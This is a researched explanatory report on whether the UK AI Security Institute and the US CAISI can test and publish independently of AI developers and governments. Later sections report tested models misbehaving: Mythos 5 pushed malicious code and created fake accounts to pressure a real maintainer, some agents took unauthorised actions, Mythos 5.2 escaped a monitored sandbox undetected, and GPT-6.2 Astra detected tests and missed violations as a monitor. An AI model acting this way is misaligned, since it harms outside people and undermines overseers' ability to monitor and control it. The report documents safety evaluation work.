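# How independent are national AI Safety Institutes from AI companies and governments?

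## What are the institutes, and what would make one independent?

A national AI safety institute is a government body that tests frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day, and studies the risks they pose. The United Kingdom and the United States each announced one in November 2023, and Japan, Singapore, South Korea and Canada have since set up their own. Only a few companies build frontier models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. An institute depends on these companies for access to their models and on its government for funding. Either may dislike what it finds, so the debate about independence is over whether an institute can still reach and publish unwelcome conclusions.

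That argument has been most open in Britain and the United States. The British body is the AI Security Institute (AISI), which had "Safety" in its name until February 2025. The American one began as the US AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. By October 2026 its official name had changed again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), though CAISI remains the handier label. The change fits President Trump's instruction that federal agencies say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", which Morales reported in *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026).

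### What an institute does, and what it cannot do

The British government set out AISI's work in a policy paper, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023). AISI was to evaluate advanced AI systems, carry out basic safety research, and pass information between developers, governments, researchers and the public. Evaluation covers four areas:

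- how much a model could help someone planning a cyberattack or a chemical or biological weapon;
- what harm it might do to society, for example by manipulating people;
- how well its safeguards hold up under attack;
- whether it has abilities that would make it hard to control, such as deceiving its operators or copying itself.

In pre-deployment testing, a developer gives an institute access to a model before releasing it, and the institute's staff look for weaknesses. Developers publish some of the results. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, OpenAI's documents for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by the AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI also studies models that anyone can download. It reports on its website that two Chinese open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, perform about as well on cyber tasks as closed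 frontier models released four to seven months earlier, compared with a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. Ministers can use this gap to estimate how long a dangerous capability will stay in a few companies' hands.

CAISI does similar work, with more focus on foreign policy. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards. According to NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the office is responsible for signing voluntary agreements with developers and leading unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security. It also checks rival countries' systems for hidden backdoors and helps industry write voluntary standards.

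Neither institute licenses models, certifies them as safe, fines developers or blocks releases. The British government said at the start that AISI is "not a regulator", that its evaluations are not a pass/fail test, and that it takes no responsibility for release decisions. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US institute, described hers in the same way in CSIS's *The U.S. Vision for AI Safety* (2024), a public interview at a Washington think tank. Her staff had just published draft guidance on preventing the misuse of powerful models, with seven objectives and 21 recommended practices, which developers were free to ignore. Transformer reported two years later that nobody in the federal government or at the developers had a legal duty to listen to CAISI. The British position has changed little. In October 2025 the government answered a House of Lords question about giving AISI binding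 regulatory functions, reproduced by Parallel Parliament as *AI Security Institute* (2025). The minister, Baroness Lloyd of Effra, made no commitment and said that existing regulators should deal with most AI systems at the point of use.

A government can still stop a model using powers held by other parts of government. In 2026 the US Commerce Department, which includes NIST, imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable. CAISI seems to have tested the model days before it went offline, but according to Transformer, CAISI's evaluations had little influence on the outcome.

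### Where AISI and CAISI sit in government

AISI grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, which the prime minister and the technology secretary announced in April 2023. That November the government turned the taskforce into a permanent institute within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Prime Minister Andy Burnham abolished the department in July 2026, but AISI's website still describes the institute as one of its directorates.

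The host is now the Cabinet Office, which listed AISI among its new responsibilities in *Machinery of Government changes* (2026). Two days later, *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026) specified that responsibility would go to the new Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet, which combines No 10 with the core of the Cabinet Office. Ball (2026), in *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance*, calls this new office a separate department. The sources differ somewhat on how to describe the host, but they leave little doubt about the line of command. AISI belongs to the prime minister's own part of government, alongside a taskforce meant to spread AI through the public sector and use it to produce growth.

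The government put AISI there by announcement. No act of Parliament requires AISI to exist, sets out its work or assigns it to a minister, and it has no statutory duty to report to MPs. In September 2026 the chair of the Commons Business and Trade Committee, Liam Byrne, complained in *Business and Trade Committee meeting* (2026) that AISI had taken almost two months to respond to a request for a meeting. He asked AISI's director for a new date and copied in the Minister for Artificial Intelligence.

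CAISI's legal position is much the same. Kelly traced the institute's origin to President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, a presidential instruction to federal agencies that needs no vote in Congress. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The office continued, and that June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it as CAISI, according to NIST. Congress provided $10 million of the office's roughly $15 million in funding this year, according to Transformer, but it has never written the office's duties into law, though bills to do so are in circulation. The administration is therefore free to rearrange the office, even though NIST, which houses it, has a statute. In October 2026 Reuters, in *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), relayed a report by the news site The Information that three senior CAISI officials were to move to the White House,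 though NIST still presents the office as its own.

### Four kinds of public body

Each institute is part of a government department. Proposals to make them more independent usually borrow from other kinds of public body, and the British government has a familiar example of each kind.

A **unit of a department** is not a separate body. One example is the Government Digital Service, which modernises public services online. Ministers direct its work and can move it to another department, as Burnham did in July 2026.

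An **arm's-length body** is one that ministers set up and fund but do not direct day to day. For example, ministers decide how much public money Arts Council England receives, and the council decides which theatres and orchestras get it.

A **statutory body** has its existence, duties or powers set out in an act of the legislature, so ministers alone cannot remove them. The Office for Budget Responsibility, which produces the official economic and public finance forecasts, has been a statutory body since 2011.

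A **regulator** can issue binding orders and penalise those who disobey. Ofcom does this for television and telecoms, and it enforces the Online Safety Act.

The labels overlap because they describe different things: who directs the body, its legal basis, and what it can make others do. Ofcom is a regulator with a statutory basis that works at arm's length from ministers. The Office for Budget Responsibility also has a statutory basis and works at arm's length, but it cannot order the chancellor to change a tax. Its act protects its freedom of judgement and gives it a right to the government information it needs for its forecasts. A statute can therefore grant a specific right, such as access to information, without creating a regulator.

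A body can also have legal powers without any distance from government. The Investment Security Unit screens company takeovers for national security risks, under an act that allows the government to block them. It is an ordinary team of civil servants, a minister makes the decisions, and it changed departments in the same July 2026 reshuffle as AISI. The American export controls on Mythos and Fable were a similar case. The Commerce Department had the legal power, and Transformer describes the decision as the outcome of a struggle among people the president listens to.

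A body that is independent of ministers can still have close ties to AI developers. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British research funder, has its own act of Parliament and wide freedom to choose projects. Its chair, Matt Clifford, took a senior role at Anthropic in 2026 and intended to keep the ARIA post. In *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), Chi Onwurah, chair of the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, called this a clear conflict of interest and asked the government what safeguards it had put in place.

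### Five channels of influence

Legal form therefore only partly determines how independent an institute is. Developers and ministers can influence an institute through five channels. The test for each is who holds a veto, whether or not they have used it. A developer can have excellent relations with an institute for years and still be free to end them.

| Channel | What it covers | Who can say no? |
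|---|---|---|
| Access to models | Which models the institute sees, how early, and how deeply it may probe them | Who can refuse to hand over a model? |
| Staff | Who leads the institute, who works there, and where they come from | Who can block an appointment or undo it? |
| Money | The budget and the computing power for tests | Who can refuse next year's funds? |
| Mandate | Which risks the institute studies, and for what purpose | Who can strike a subject off the list? |
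| Publication | What Parliament, Congress and the public learn of the findings | Who can stop a report from coming out? |

The institutes depend mostly on developers for access to AI systems. The British government acknowledged in 2023 that AISI's work would "depend on access to frontier AI systems". Leading companies had already promised the Taskforce priority access, but the government could only commit to seeking the same for AISI. This access is voluntary, meaning a developer may refuse it without legal penalty.

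Ministers or the president's appointees hold most of the other vetoes, but developers have some influence over staffing. AISI says it has more than 100 technical staff, including senior people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and its founding plan provided for secondments, in which a company lends out an employee. Someone who expects to return to a developer may hesitate to embarrass it. This danger is usually called regulatory capture, in which a public body's decisions come to favour the industry it oversees. The incentive is the same here, although the term fits a little loosely because the institutes don't regulate anyone.

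An institute's mandate is easier to overlook, because it can change without biasing any individual test. NIST describes CAISI as "industry's primary point of contact" in the US government and expects it to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by other countries. An office with that mandate may measure a model's hacking skills accurately, but it is in a poor position to tell a foreign government that the measurements justify a new rule.

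When someone else controls publication, an institute can still run its tests, but outsiders cannot tell whether silence means the testers found nothing. Transformer reported that in June 2026 the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its model assessments. NIST has since added an entry on GLM-5.3, a Chinese model released in August, to its list of CAISI's work, so the halt was either partial or temporary. Publishing a critical report on an American model would be a harder test of whether CAISI can publish freely.

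The channels also affect one another. A developer that can withhold its next model from an institute has some influence over what the institute publishes about the last one, even if it never asks for changes.

### Why independence matters, and why some closeness does too

A state institute has to add something to the tests that developers run on their own models. When the British government set up AISI, most evaluations of the leading models took place inside the companies that built them, and nobody outside could verify the results. It therefore argued for external evaluations "independent of commercial pressures". Independence from ministers matters for the same reason. A government counting on AI for economic growth has its own reasons to prefer a reassuring result, and foreign governments and the public will discount that result if they think the testers had to give it.

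Complete separation would have drawbacks, however. The first is that a body well outside government would have trouble getting classified information. To judge whether a model gives real help with a weapon, a tester has to know how such weapons work, and much of that knowledge is secret. The British government argued in 2023 that only governments can run evaluations of this sort. Kelly made a similar point about her institute, which drew on the defence and intelligence agencies for cyber risks and on the departments for health, energy and homeland security for biological ones.

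Institutes also depend on the industry for expertise, because most people who understand frontier models in detail learned about them at a developer. Paul Christiano, CAISI's head of AI safety, used to lead work on model alignment at OpenAI, which means getting models to do what people intend. An institute that refused to hire from the industry would be more independent of it but probably much worse at its job.

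Closeness to government also gives an institute more influence. Transformer judged AISI the more influential of the two institutes within its own government, although neither can issue orders. AISI works with the National Cyber Security Centre, and its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the prime minister's adviser on AI. AISI also has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff, so closeness doesn't explain all of the difference. Still, a finding that goes straight to the prime minister's adviser is more likely to change a decision than one that stays in a standards agency until someone asks for it.

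An episode in November 2026 shows how hard it is to separate the two aims. In their *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), AISI's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, warned him that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. They also wrote that current safety techniques have "significant limitations", a passage quoted in The Straits Times article *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). AISI, a unit of Burnham's own office, had given him bad news plainly, and he cited the letter to a parliamentary committee the next day. A more distant institute might not have had his attention. But the letter became public because Burnham asked AISI to publish it, according to the Prime Minister's Office in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), and it supported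 the international agreement on AI that he was proposing that same afternoon. The letter is therefore much weaker evidence of what AISI could publish if a prime minister objected than of what it can tell him.

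## Can an institute test a model if the developer or another government objects?

An institute can often test a model without permission. AISI and CAISI can download a Chinese open model such as DeepSeek V4-Pro, and once a company sells a model to the public, they can use it much as other customers do. A refusal matters when the developer has not yet released the model or supplies it only to selected customers. Neither institute has the legal power to demand a model in those cases. In September 2026 Anthropic withheld such a model from AISI, and later that month Politico reported that the White House had asked both Anthropic and OpenAI to withhold new models from AISI.

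### What developers hand over, and what stays secret

CAISI signs agreements with individual developers. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed terms in 2024 and have since renegotiated them. Google, Microsoft and xAI signed in 2026, according to The Next Web, a technology news site. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments, some of them on unreleased models, according to SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews*.

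Developers sometimes give CAISI a version of a model with reduced safeguards, which ordinary customers don't get. Testers can learn little about a model's knowledge of nerve agents if it refuses every question about them, and someone may later find a way round the refusals. Reducing the safeguards lets testers measure the underlying ability. According to Transformer, CAISI's job includes giving the developer feedback after testing.

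In a written answer to Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the minister Kanishka Narayan said that AISI tests models "in voluntary collaboration" with developers, before and after release. He said it had tested more than 30 models since November 2023.

Public descriptions of these arrangements give little detail on the terms that matter most for independence: how long before release a developer must deliver a model, what it may mark as confidential, and whether it can delay or veto a report. The British government also won't always reveal which developers have cooperated. In January 2026 a parliamentarian noted that Google DeepMind had given AISI early access to Gemini 3, and asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had done the same with their latest models. Narayan (2026) replied in *Artificial Intelligence* that the government does not give "a running commentary" on testing.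 A developer can therefore refuse AISI's request without the public knowing, unless the company or a journalist discloses the refusal.

AISI has published critical findings about Anthropic's models by name. But in December 2026 it published results for a model it called only "Derwent", without disclosing the developer, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the tests. This suggests that AISI can sometimes publish results on the condition, or at least the understanding, that it won't name the developer.

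### The dispute of 2024

At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, governments and leading developers agreed to cooperate on testing, but within months they were disputing whether the companies had kept their word. In a report published on 28 May 2024, the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee praised the "impressive and growing" team at the UK's new institute but expressed "major concern" that it could not get access to developers' future models, Research Professional News reported. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body on the social effects of AI and data, also criticised the reliance on voluntary access that year.

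Access later improved, as the count of 30 models by October 2025 suggests, but the legal position did not change. By 2026, AISI also had a problem that MPs had not been discussing in 2024. A developer willing to share a model might still hesitate because its own government objected.

### Washington takes an interest in who gets the models

On 12 June 2026 the US government issued the export control directive that took Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models offline. According to Third Way, a Washington think tank, it acted after another company found a jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards) and alerted officials who had taken no part in the earlier safety evaluations. The models were unavailable worldwide for 18 days, according to Rasser (2026), *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*. Anthropic got the controls lifted by tightening its safeguards and offering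 the US government expanded early access, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*.

On 17 July, CNBC reported that the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Both developers had been limiting their strongest cybersecurity models to approved partners, Anthropic through Project Glasswing and OpenAI through a programme called Daybreak. CNBC's two unnamed sources said the government now had to agree to the partner lists, as Constantin (2026) summarised in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*. The White House responded that participation was "voluntary". Both accounts may be partly true, since a company that has just had two products offline for 18 days may readily agree to take part.

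Approving a list of users is different from licensing a release, and the CNBC report concerned companies and other users in general, not AISI in particular. But an institute abroad is also an outside user, so if Washington has a say over the list, it has a say over the institute's access. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) warned the same month that restricting access for institutes outside the United States would weaken the evidence governments need in a shared crisis, such as a global financial crash.

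### September and October 2026

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September. About a week later, the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had given comparable American organisations access before the release, but not AISI. This was the first time a developer had kept a major model from AISI before launch, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. AISI couldn't buy access after the launch because Anthropic was supplying the model only to approved partners, all in the United States.

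Anthropic did not publicly explain the decision. It faced no penalty, and the Cabinet Office did not criticise it. A spokesperson told ITPro that AISI still worked closely with developers, "including Anthropic", and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release the previous week. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) mentions that AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged the lack of access in a letter to a Commons committee.

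On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later Politico reported that the White House had asked the two companies not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity. A senior official told Politico the aim was to ensure American systems were secure before partners received the models. The official said the request was made "because they're American companies" and the same policy applied to every new frontier model. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg on 25 September.

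This was nominally a request for a delay, since AISI could test the model once the Americans had finished. But early tests are useful because the developer can still fix a weakness or postpone the launch. If the American review lasts until launch day, AISI loses the chance to test early, just as it would if it were refused.

The administration backed down within weeks. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that American developers could again give AISI early access without getting into trouble with the White House, according to a Reuters story in The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). On 12 October Narayan, by now Minister for Artificial Intelligence, confirmed that AISI was evaluating the latest generation of models after "work with leading AI developers and the US Government" (Cabinet Office, *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI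 risks*, 2026). He also told Parliament that day that the government could not rely solely on the companies to assess the risks of their own models (Narayan, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, 2026), though it still relied on them to provide the models.

*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) says the interruption lasted 17 days, counting from one newspaper report to the other. But the White House may have made its request some time before Politico heard about it, and AISI's trouble with Anthropic had begun by 1 September.

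The best evidence that access returned came on 2 December, when AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) presented results from pre-deployment testing of models including Anthropic's Mythos 5.2. 凤凰网 reported that AISI had a pre-release version with the safeguards switched off, so Anthropic had restored deep access as well as early access. The Next Web had suggested in September that the next launch would show whether Mythos 5.1 was an exception. By that standard, Mythos 5.1 now looks like one, but Opus 5.5 came in between, and Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, counted Opus 5.5 as a second model that Anthropic had declined to submit.

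### What Anthropic chose and what Washington asked

The September events suggest, but do not establish, that Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 because the White House told it to. Politico reported that Anthropic appeared to have gone along with the request so far, citing Mythos 5.1 as the example. The company's launch announcement fits this explanation. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that it was coordinating with the US government to extend access to more partners at home and abroad. Anthropic had also developed one of the model's two access schemes, for life scientists, with the government.

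OpenAI's behaviour in the same week is hard to reconcile with the White House having the same policy for every new frontier model. OpenAI gave AISI access to GPT-6 Astra before releasing it on 3 September, although it classed the model's cybersecurity capability as "critical". If there was such a policy, either OpenAI ignored it or officials had not yet applied it to OpenAI. The policy also can't have been very old, because AISI had tested Mythos 5 and Fable 5 before the export controls in June.

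Anthropic probably had some freedom to decide otherwise on 1 September, but it was in a weaker position than OpenAI. The US government had shut down Anthropic's models in June and restored them after the company offered officials more access. Anthropic therefore had good reason to avoid another quarrel, whether or not officials had explicitly instructed it about AISI. According to the Financial Times, UK officials suspected that the company was falling into line with the administration, as part of a wider protectionist turn among American developers. Anthropic wasn't singling Britain out, since the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, began testing the older Mythos 5 in September and did not have Mythos 5.1 either.

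AISI had no legal means of reversing the decision, whether Anthropic or the White House made it. To test a model, it now needs the developer's consent and, in practice, at least the US government's tolerance. CAISI is in a different position because the government most able to object to its testing is its own. The US administration, which could keep models from AISI, was asking for American tests to come first.

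### Is goodwill a good bargain?

Defenders of voluntary access can point to its speed. Anthropic announced the first Mythos model in April 2026, and AISI found that it was the first model to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a computer network. It succeeded in three of ten attempts. Ministers cited AISI's testing within about a week of the announcement, in a letter to business leaders dated 15 April and signed by the security minister (Jarvis, 2026, *Open letter to businesses on AI cyber threats*). A government that had to establish its right to the model in court could hardly have moved so fast.

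Goodwill may also bring deeper access. A developer forced to share a model could comply narrowly, by sending the ordinary version with its safeguards on and answering no questions about it. This is a reasonable conjecture, and AISI did get Mythos 5.2 with the safeguards off. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit AISI's pre-deployment work with identifying dozens of vulnerabilities.

Companies may well fix many of the weaknesses that AISI reports, but under the present arrangement they decide which ones justify delaying a launch. In a House of Lords debate in June 2026, recorded in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*, a peer said that AISI had found ways round the safeguards of Fable 5 and Mythos before launch, including some that could let users extract instructions for making dangerous substances. The peer said Anthropic released the model regardless.

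Critics focus on how easily the arrangement can end. Third Way objects that developers can withdraw from a voluntary system at any time. Ed Newton-Rex, a campaigner on AI and creators' rights, wrote after the Mythos 5.1 report that an institute dependent on developers' voluntary cooperation "has no teeth", and called for mandatory testing. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, saw a "worrying precedent" and pointed to AISI's greater capacity. If only the Americans test a model first, a smaller team than AISI's does the work.

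Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a London think tank, was harsher about Britain's position. He wrote that Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset, and that any British strategy that relies on AISI for more than the next two years "is unserious". The October reversal is evidence against the most pessimistic version of his argument, since the administration could have kept the restriction and didn't. But it does little to show that access will last, because the administration can presumably restrict it again.

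The Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, takes a position between the two camps. The MPs called AISI's work "invaluable" and accepted that voluntary cooperation had made it possible, but concluded that such cooperation doesn't guarantee access before release, or any action when AISI and a company disagree about a model's safety. They list AISI's lack of legal power over access as a gap to fill, while acknowledging that most of the leading developers are based in the United States and China, outside Britain's jurisdiction. A British law might therefore not have settled matters in September. Anthropic might have faced both a British legal duty to share Mythos 5.1 and an American request to withhold it, and it had already seen what the American government could do.

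### Do testers go easy on developers who might shut them out?

A more worrying possibility is that AISI softens or postpones harsh reports to avoid losing access to the next model.

In July 2026, AISI discovered that models in its cybersecurity tests had acted against real people outside the tests. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer into accepting it, though it caused no real harm (AISI, 2026). AISI published a report on the incident, and Anthropic withheld its next Mythos model on 1 September. The timing could make AISI's staff nervous, but retaliation is a poor explanation because AISI's testers had also caught OpenAI's agents taking unauthorised actions, and OpenAI still submitted GPT-6 Astra.

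AISI's next publication is better evidence. On 23 October, less than two weeks after the minister announced that evaluations were under way, it published a detailed investigation of the same incident. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the test in simulation and questioned the model about what it was doing. Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were simulated and gave invalid justifications for this. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar problems in other companies' models but wrote that they were "particularly prominent in Mythos 5".

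The December results were also unflattering. AISI asked models to break out of a simulated sandbox, an environment that limits what a program can reach, while a monitoring system checked their actions but not their written reasoning. In the most weakly protected sandbox, Mythos 5.2 escaped without setting off an alarm in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. This excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused to try. AISI published these results only weeks after regaining access, so it was evidently still willing to criticise Anthropic.

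These publications are evidence against the idea that AISI avoids embarrassing the companies it depends on. They are weaker evidence about smaller concessions, such as softening the wording of a report or holding it until after a launch. Anthropic had also published its own analysis of the July incident, so AISI was not exposing something the company had kept quiet. The public record is even less helpful for judging CAISI. Its comparison of DeepSeek V4 Pro with other models doesn't test whether it defers to developers, because anyone can download DeepSeek's model and the company had no access to withdraw. The administration's halt to CAISI's publications in June is evidence of political control, which is a different problem from going easy on a developer. To detect a softened finding, an outsider would need to compare the testers' draft with the published version and see what the developer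 wrote to the testers between the two. A government that will not confirm which companies have submitted their models is unlikely to release that correspondence.

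## Who chooses the institutes' staff, budgets and priorities?

Many of the institutes' senior technical staff used to work for the companies whose models they now test. Politicians choose most of the directors, set the budgets and decide which risks the institutes prioritize.

### Moving between developers and government

| Person | Post | Link to a developer |
|---|---|---|
| Jade Leung | AISI's chief technology officer until September 2026, then vice-chair | Worked on governance at OpenAI |
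| Geoffrey Irving | AISI's chief scientist | Worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind |
| Ian Hogarth | Chair of the Frontier AI Taskforce and then of AISI | Had invested in Anthropic |
| Paul Christiano | CAISI's head of AI safety | Led work on model alignment at OpenAI |
| Elizabeth Kelly | First director of the US institute, until early 2025 | Joined Anthropic after leaving |
| Collin Burns | Head of CAISI for four days in April 2026 | Had been a researcher at Anthropic |

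The directors have mostly come from government. Kelly came from the White House, according to *The Role of AISIs in AI Governance* (Reich 2025), a talk by a Stanford political philosopher who worked at her institute. Transformer reported that AISI's interim director from September 2025 had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. AISI's current director, Henry de Zoete, used to advise Prime Minister Rishi Sunak on AI.

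Both countries apply their general civil service rules on conflicts of interest. US law makes it a crime for federal employees to take part in a matter that affects their own finances, including shares they hold or a job they are negotiating. Under ethics regulations, they should also stand aside for a year from matters involving a former employer, unless their agency clears them. British civil servants must declare their interests, and for one or two years after leaving, depending on rank, they need permission to take many outside jobs. The government can impose a waiting period or a ban on lobbying. Hogarth agreed in 2023 to sell his personal holdings in companies building the large general-purpose models that the taskforce would study.

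These rules deal fairly well with shares and job offers, but they can do less about old loyalties or someone's vague hope of returning to a developer in a few years. The usual remedy is recusal, where an official stands aside from a particular decision. In the ARIA case, the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee asked whether the government would ever judge a conflict too serious for recusal to resolve. Recusal would be awkward at AISI too, because if everyone who had worked at OpenAI stood aside from testing its models, the institute would have to test them without some of the people who understand them best.

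### Does a career at OpenAI make a tester biased?

Few people have the skills for this work, and AISI has to compete with developers for them. Cavanaugh and Camilleri call technical staff AISI's most critical asset and credit AISI with bringing top people into government on lower salaries than industry pays. Accepting lower pay is some evidence of good faith, since anyone who mainly wanted to help OpenAI could earn more working there, but it also gives staff a financial reason to return to industry.

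A career history shows only a possible motive for bias. To show actual bias, a critic would need evidence such as AISI consistently reporting milder results for one developer than outside evaluators did for the same models, or testers often taking jobs at a company soon after clearing its product. Records of who recused themselves from which tests would also help.

Leung and Irving both once worked for OpenAI, but AISI's published findings don't fit a pattern of favouring former employers. Its letter to the prime minister in November, summarised in ai-monitor's *#waskannschonpassieren* (2026), a post on a German blog, contained several unflattering results for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. The model identified that it was being tested in 85% of runs, although the testers had tried to disguise the tests. When AISI used it to check another model's behaviour, it missed 19% of known violations, and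 51% when it was also given the other model's written reasoning. AISI has been at least as hard on Anthropic.

CAISI's record is harder to interpret. Transformer noted that the developers' safety documents that list vulnerabilities found by AISI list none found by CAISI. A captured institute might produce such a record, but so might a small, poorly funded one. The developers also decide what these documents include.

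Reich said companies can benefit from testing even if no tester favours them. A developer that submits its model can say that outsiders have tested it, and can cite those tests if a disaster leads to lawsuits. Reich worried that the public would mistake narrow tests for a general certificate of safety, and said the staff were "always at pains" to deny that they issued one.

### Budgets

The US institute began with almost no money of its own. Reich, who worked there from April 2024 to January 2025, said Congress had neither authorised nor funded it at that time. It ran on what he called "couch change" from the Commerce Department's budget, which kept it small. Reich said one of his chief qualifications was that he cost the government nothing. Stanford lent him to the institute under a law that lets outside organisations, often universities or foundations, pay for people to work as federal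 employees. An agency with little money can hire good people this way, but only if an outside organisation is willing to pay for them.

Congress now provides most of CAISI's budget of roughly $15 million. The rest is one year's share of a two-year, $10 million loan from the federal Technology Modernization Fund. Some members of the House tried to authorise more in June, but Transformer reported that a committee ceiling limited them to $20 million.

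British ministers have funded AISI far more generously. The multi-year 2025 Spending Review allotted it £240 million, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. Spread over three or four years, that is £60 million to £80 million a year, which is consistent with Transformer's mid-2026 estimate that AISI had almost six times CAISI's funding. On 24 October, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) confirmed an additional £120 million, which the chancellor, John Healey, included in his Budget four days later, according to Koopman's *Budget 2026* (2026). The £120 million is a total rather than an annual sum, but it is roughly ten times CAISI's funding for 2026.

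A large budget lets AISI hire more of its own experts and run more of its own tests, which makes it more independent of developers but not of ministers, who can give it less next time. Healey also funded related bodies, including a £40 million National Agentic Security Unit to detect and respond to AI systems that escape their intended controls. AISI studies this risk too, so ministers could move that work to the new unit if they became unhappy with AISI.

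OpenAI and Anthropic will also give a new British government AI Biosecurity Lab up to £200 million in credits for using their models, according to HM Treasury. AISI doesn't receive these credits, but they give the government that owns it another reason to stay on good terms with two of the companies AISI tests.

### The British change of name

Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, announced the AI Security Institute's new name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. Kyle (2025) explained the change ten days later in a letter to Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee. He wrote that AISI would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, which he left to other programmes in his department. It would gain a criminal misuse team to work with the Home Office on problems such as fraud and child sexual abuse. He had also instructed it to take a leading role in testing open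 and closed models from any country.

Much of the old programme survived. AISI was still to study chemical and biological weapons and cyberattacks, and it kept its links with the defence and intelligence agencies. Kyle also wrote that risks might come "from the models themselves" and not only from people misusing them. AISI's later work on models that escape sandboxes shows that it continued to study such risks.

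A month after the announcement, Reich said that only the branding had changed. He was mostly right about the research on catastrophic risks, but dropping bias as a subject was a real change. The process also shows that Kyle controlled the mandate. He removed bias, added another subject and told the institute which models to test, then informed Parliament by letter.

Heidy Khlaaf worried instead that closer work with the Ministry of Defence could lead to superficial checks that cleared AI systems for military use before they were ready. Khlaaf is chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the industry, and she thought such systems needed evaluation "insulated from industry partnerships". Her objection also applies to the government, which would both employ the testers and buy the systems they test.

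### CAISI's new priorities and its Chinese evaluations

The American renaming in June 2025 was a sharper political break. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented it as an end to using national security to justify censorship and regulation, and told CAISI to help American companies as well as test their models. The testing changed less. CAISI kept the voluntary agreements and its work on cyber and biological risks. Most of the Biden administration's hires were still at the institute when Reich left in January 2025, and Christiano remains today.

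The White House has intervened more directly in the choice of leader. In April 2026 it removed Burns after four days, partly because of the administration's hostility to Anthropic, where Burns had worked, according to Transformer. Chris Fall now leads CAISI. Having worked for a developer was evidently not disqualifying in itself, since CAISI's head of AI safety came from OpenAI and kept his job. This weakens any defence of the removal as a precaution against capture by a company that CAISI tests. Burns's successors know that the White House may dismiss a director because of which company they used to work for. A month after the removal, the Commerce Department took a description of CAISI's agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft off its website without explanation.

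Policy may also shape CAISI's findings on Chinese models. In his AI Action Plan of July 2025, President Trump told the office to evaluate Chinese models for censorship and for agreement with Communist Party talking points. That September, CAISI reported that DeepSeek's models lagged behind American ones and were easier to misuse. DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests that used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models. Lutnick used the report to warn against relying on foreign AI.

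Supporters of open-source AI objected that CAISI had presented ordinary weaknesses of open models as a Chinese threat. CAISI's comparison did include an open American model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, which partly answers this objection. AISI has separately found that leading Chinese open models trail closed frontier models by some months. CAISI's measurements may therefore be sound, even though the White House chose the subject and the commerce secretary decided what lesson to draw from the results.

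The choice of what to publish is more troubling. In late 2024 the US institute and AISI jointly published tests of models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Since the US institute was renamed CAISI, its best-known reports have been about Chinese models. An office that reports fully on foreign products but says little about domestic ones will give readers a misleading picture, even if all its numbers are correct.

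### The end of Britain's technology department

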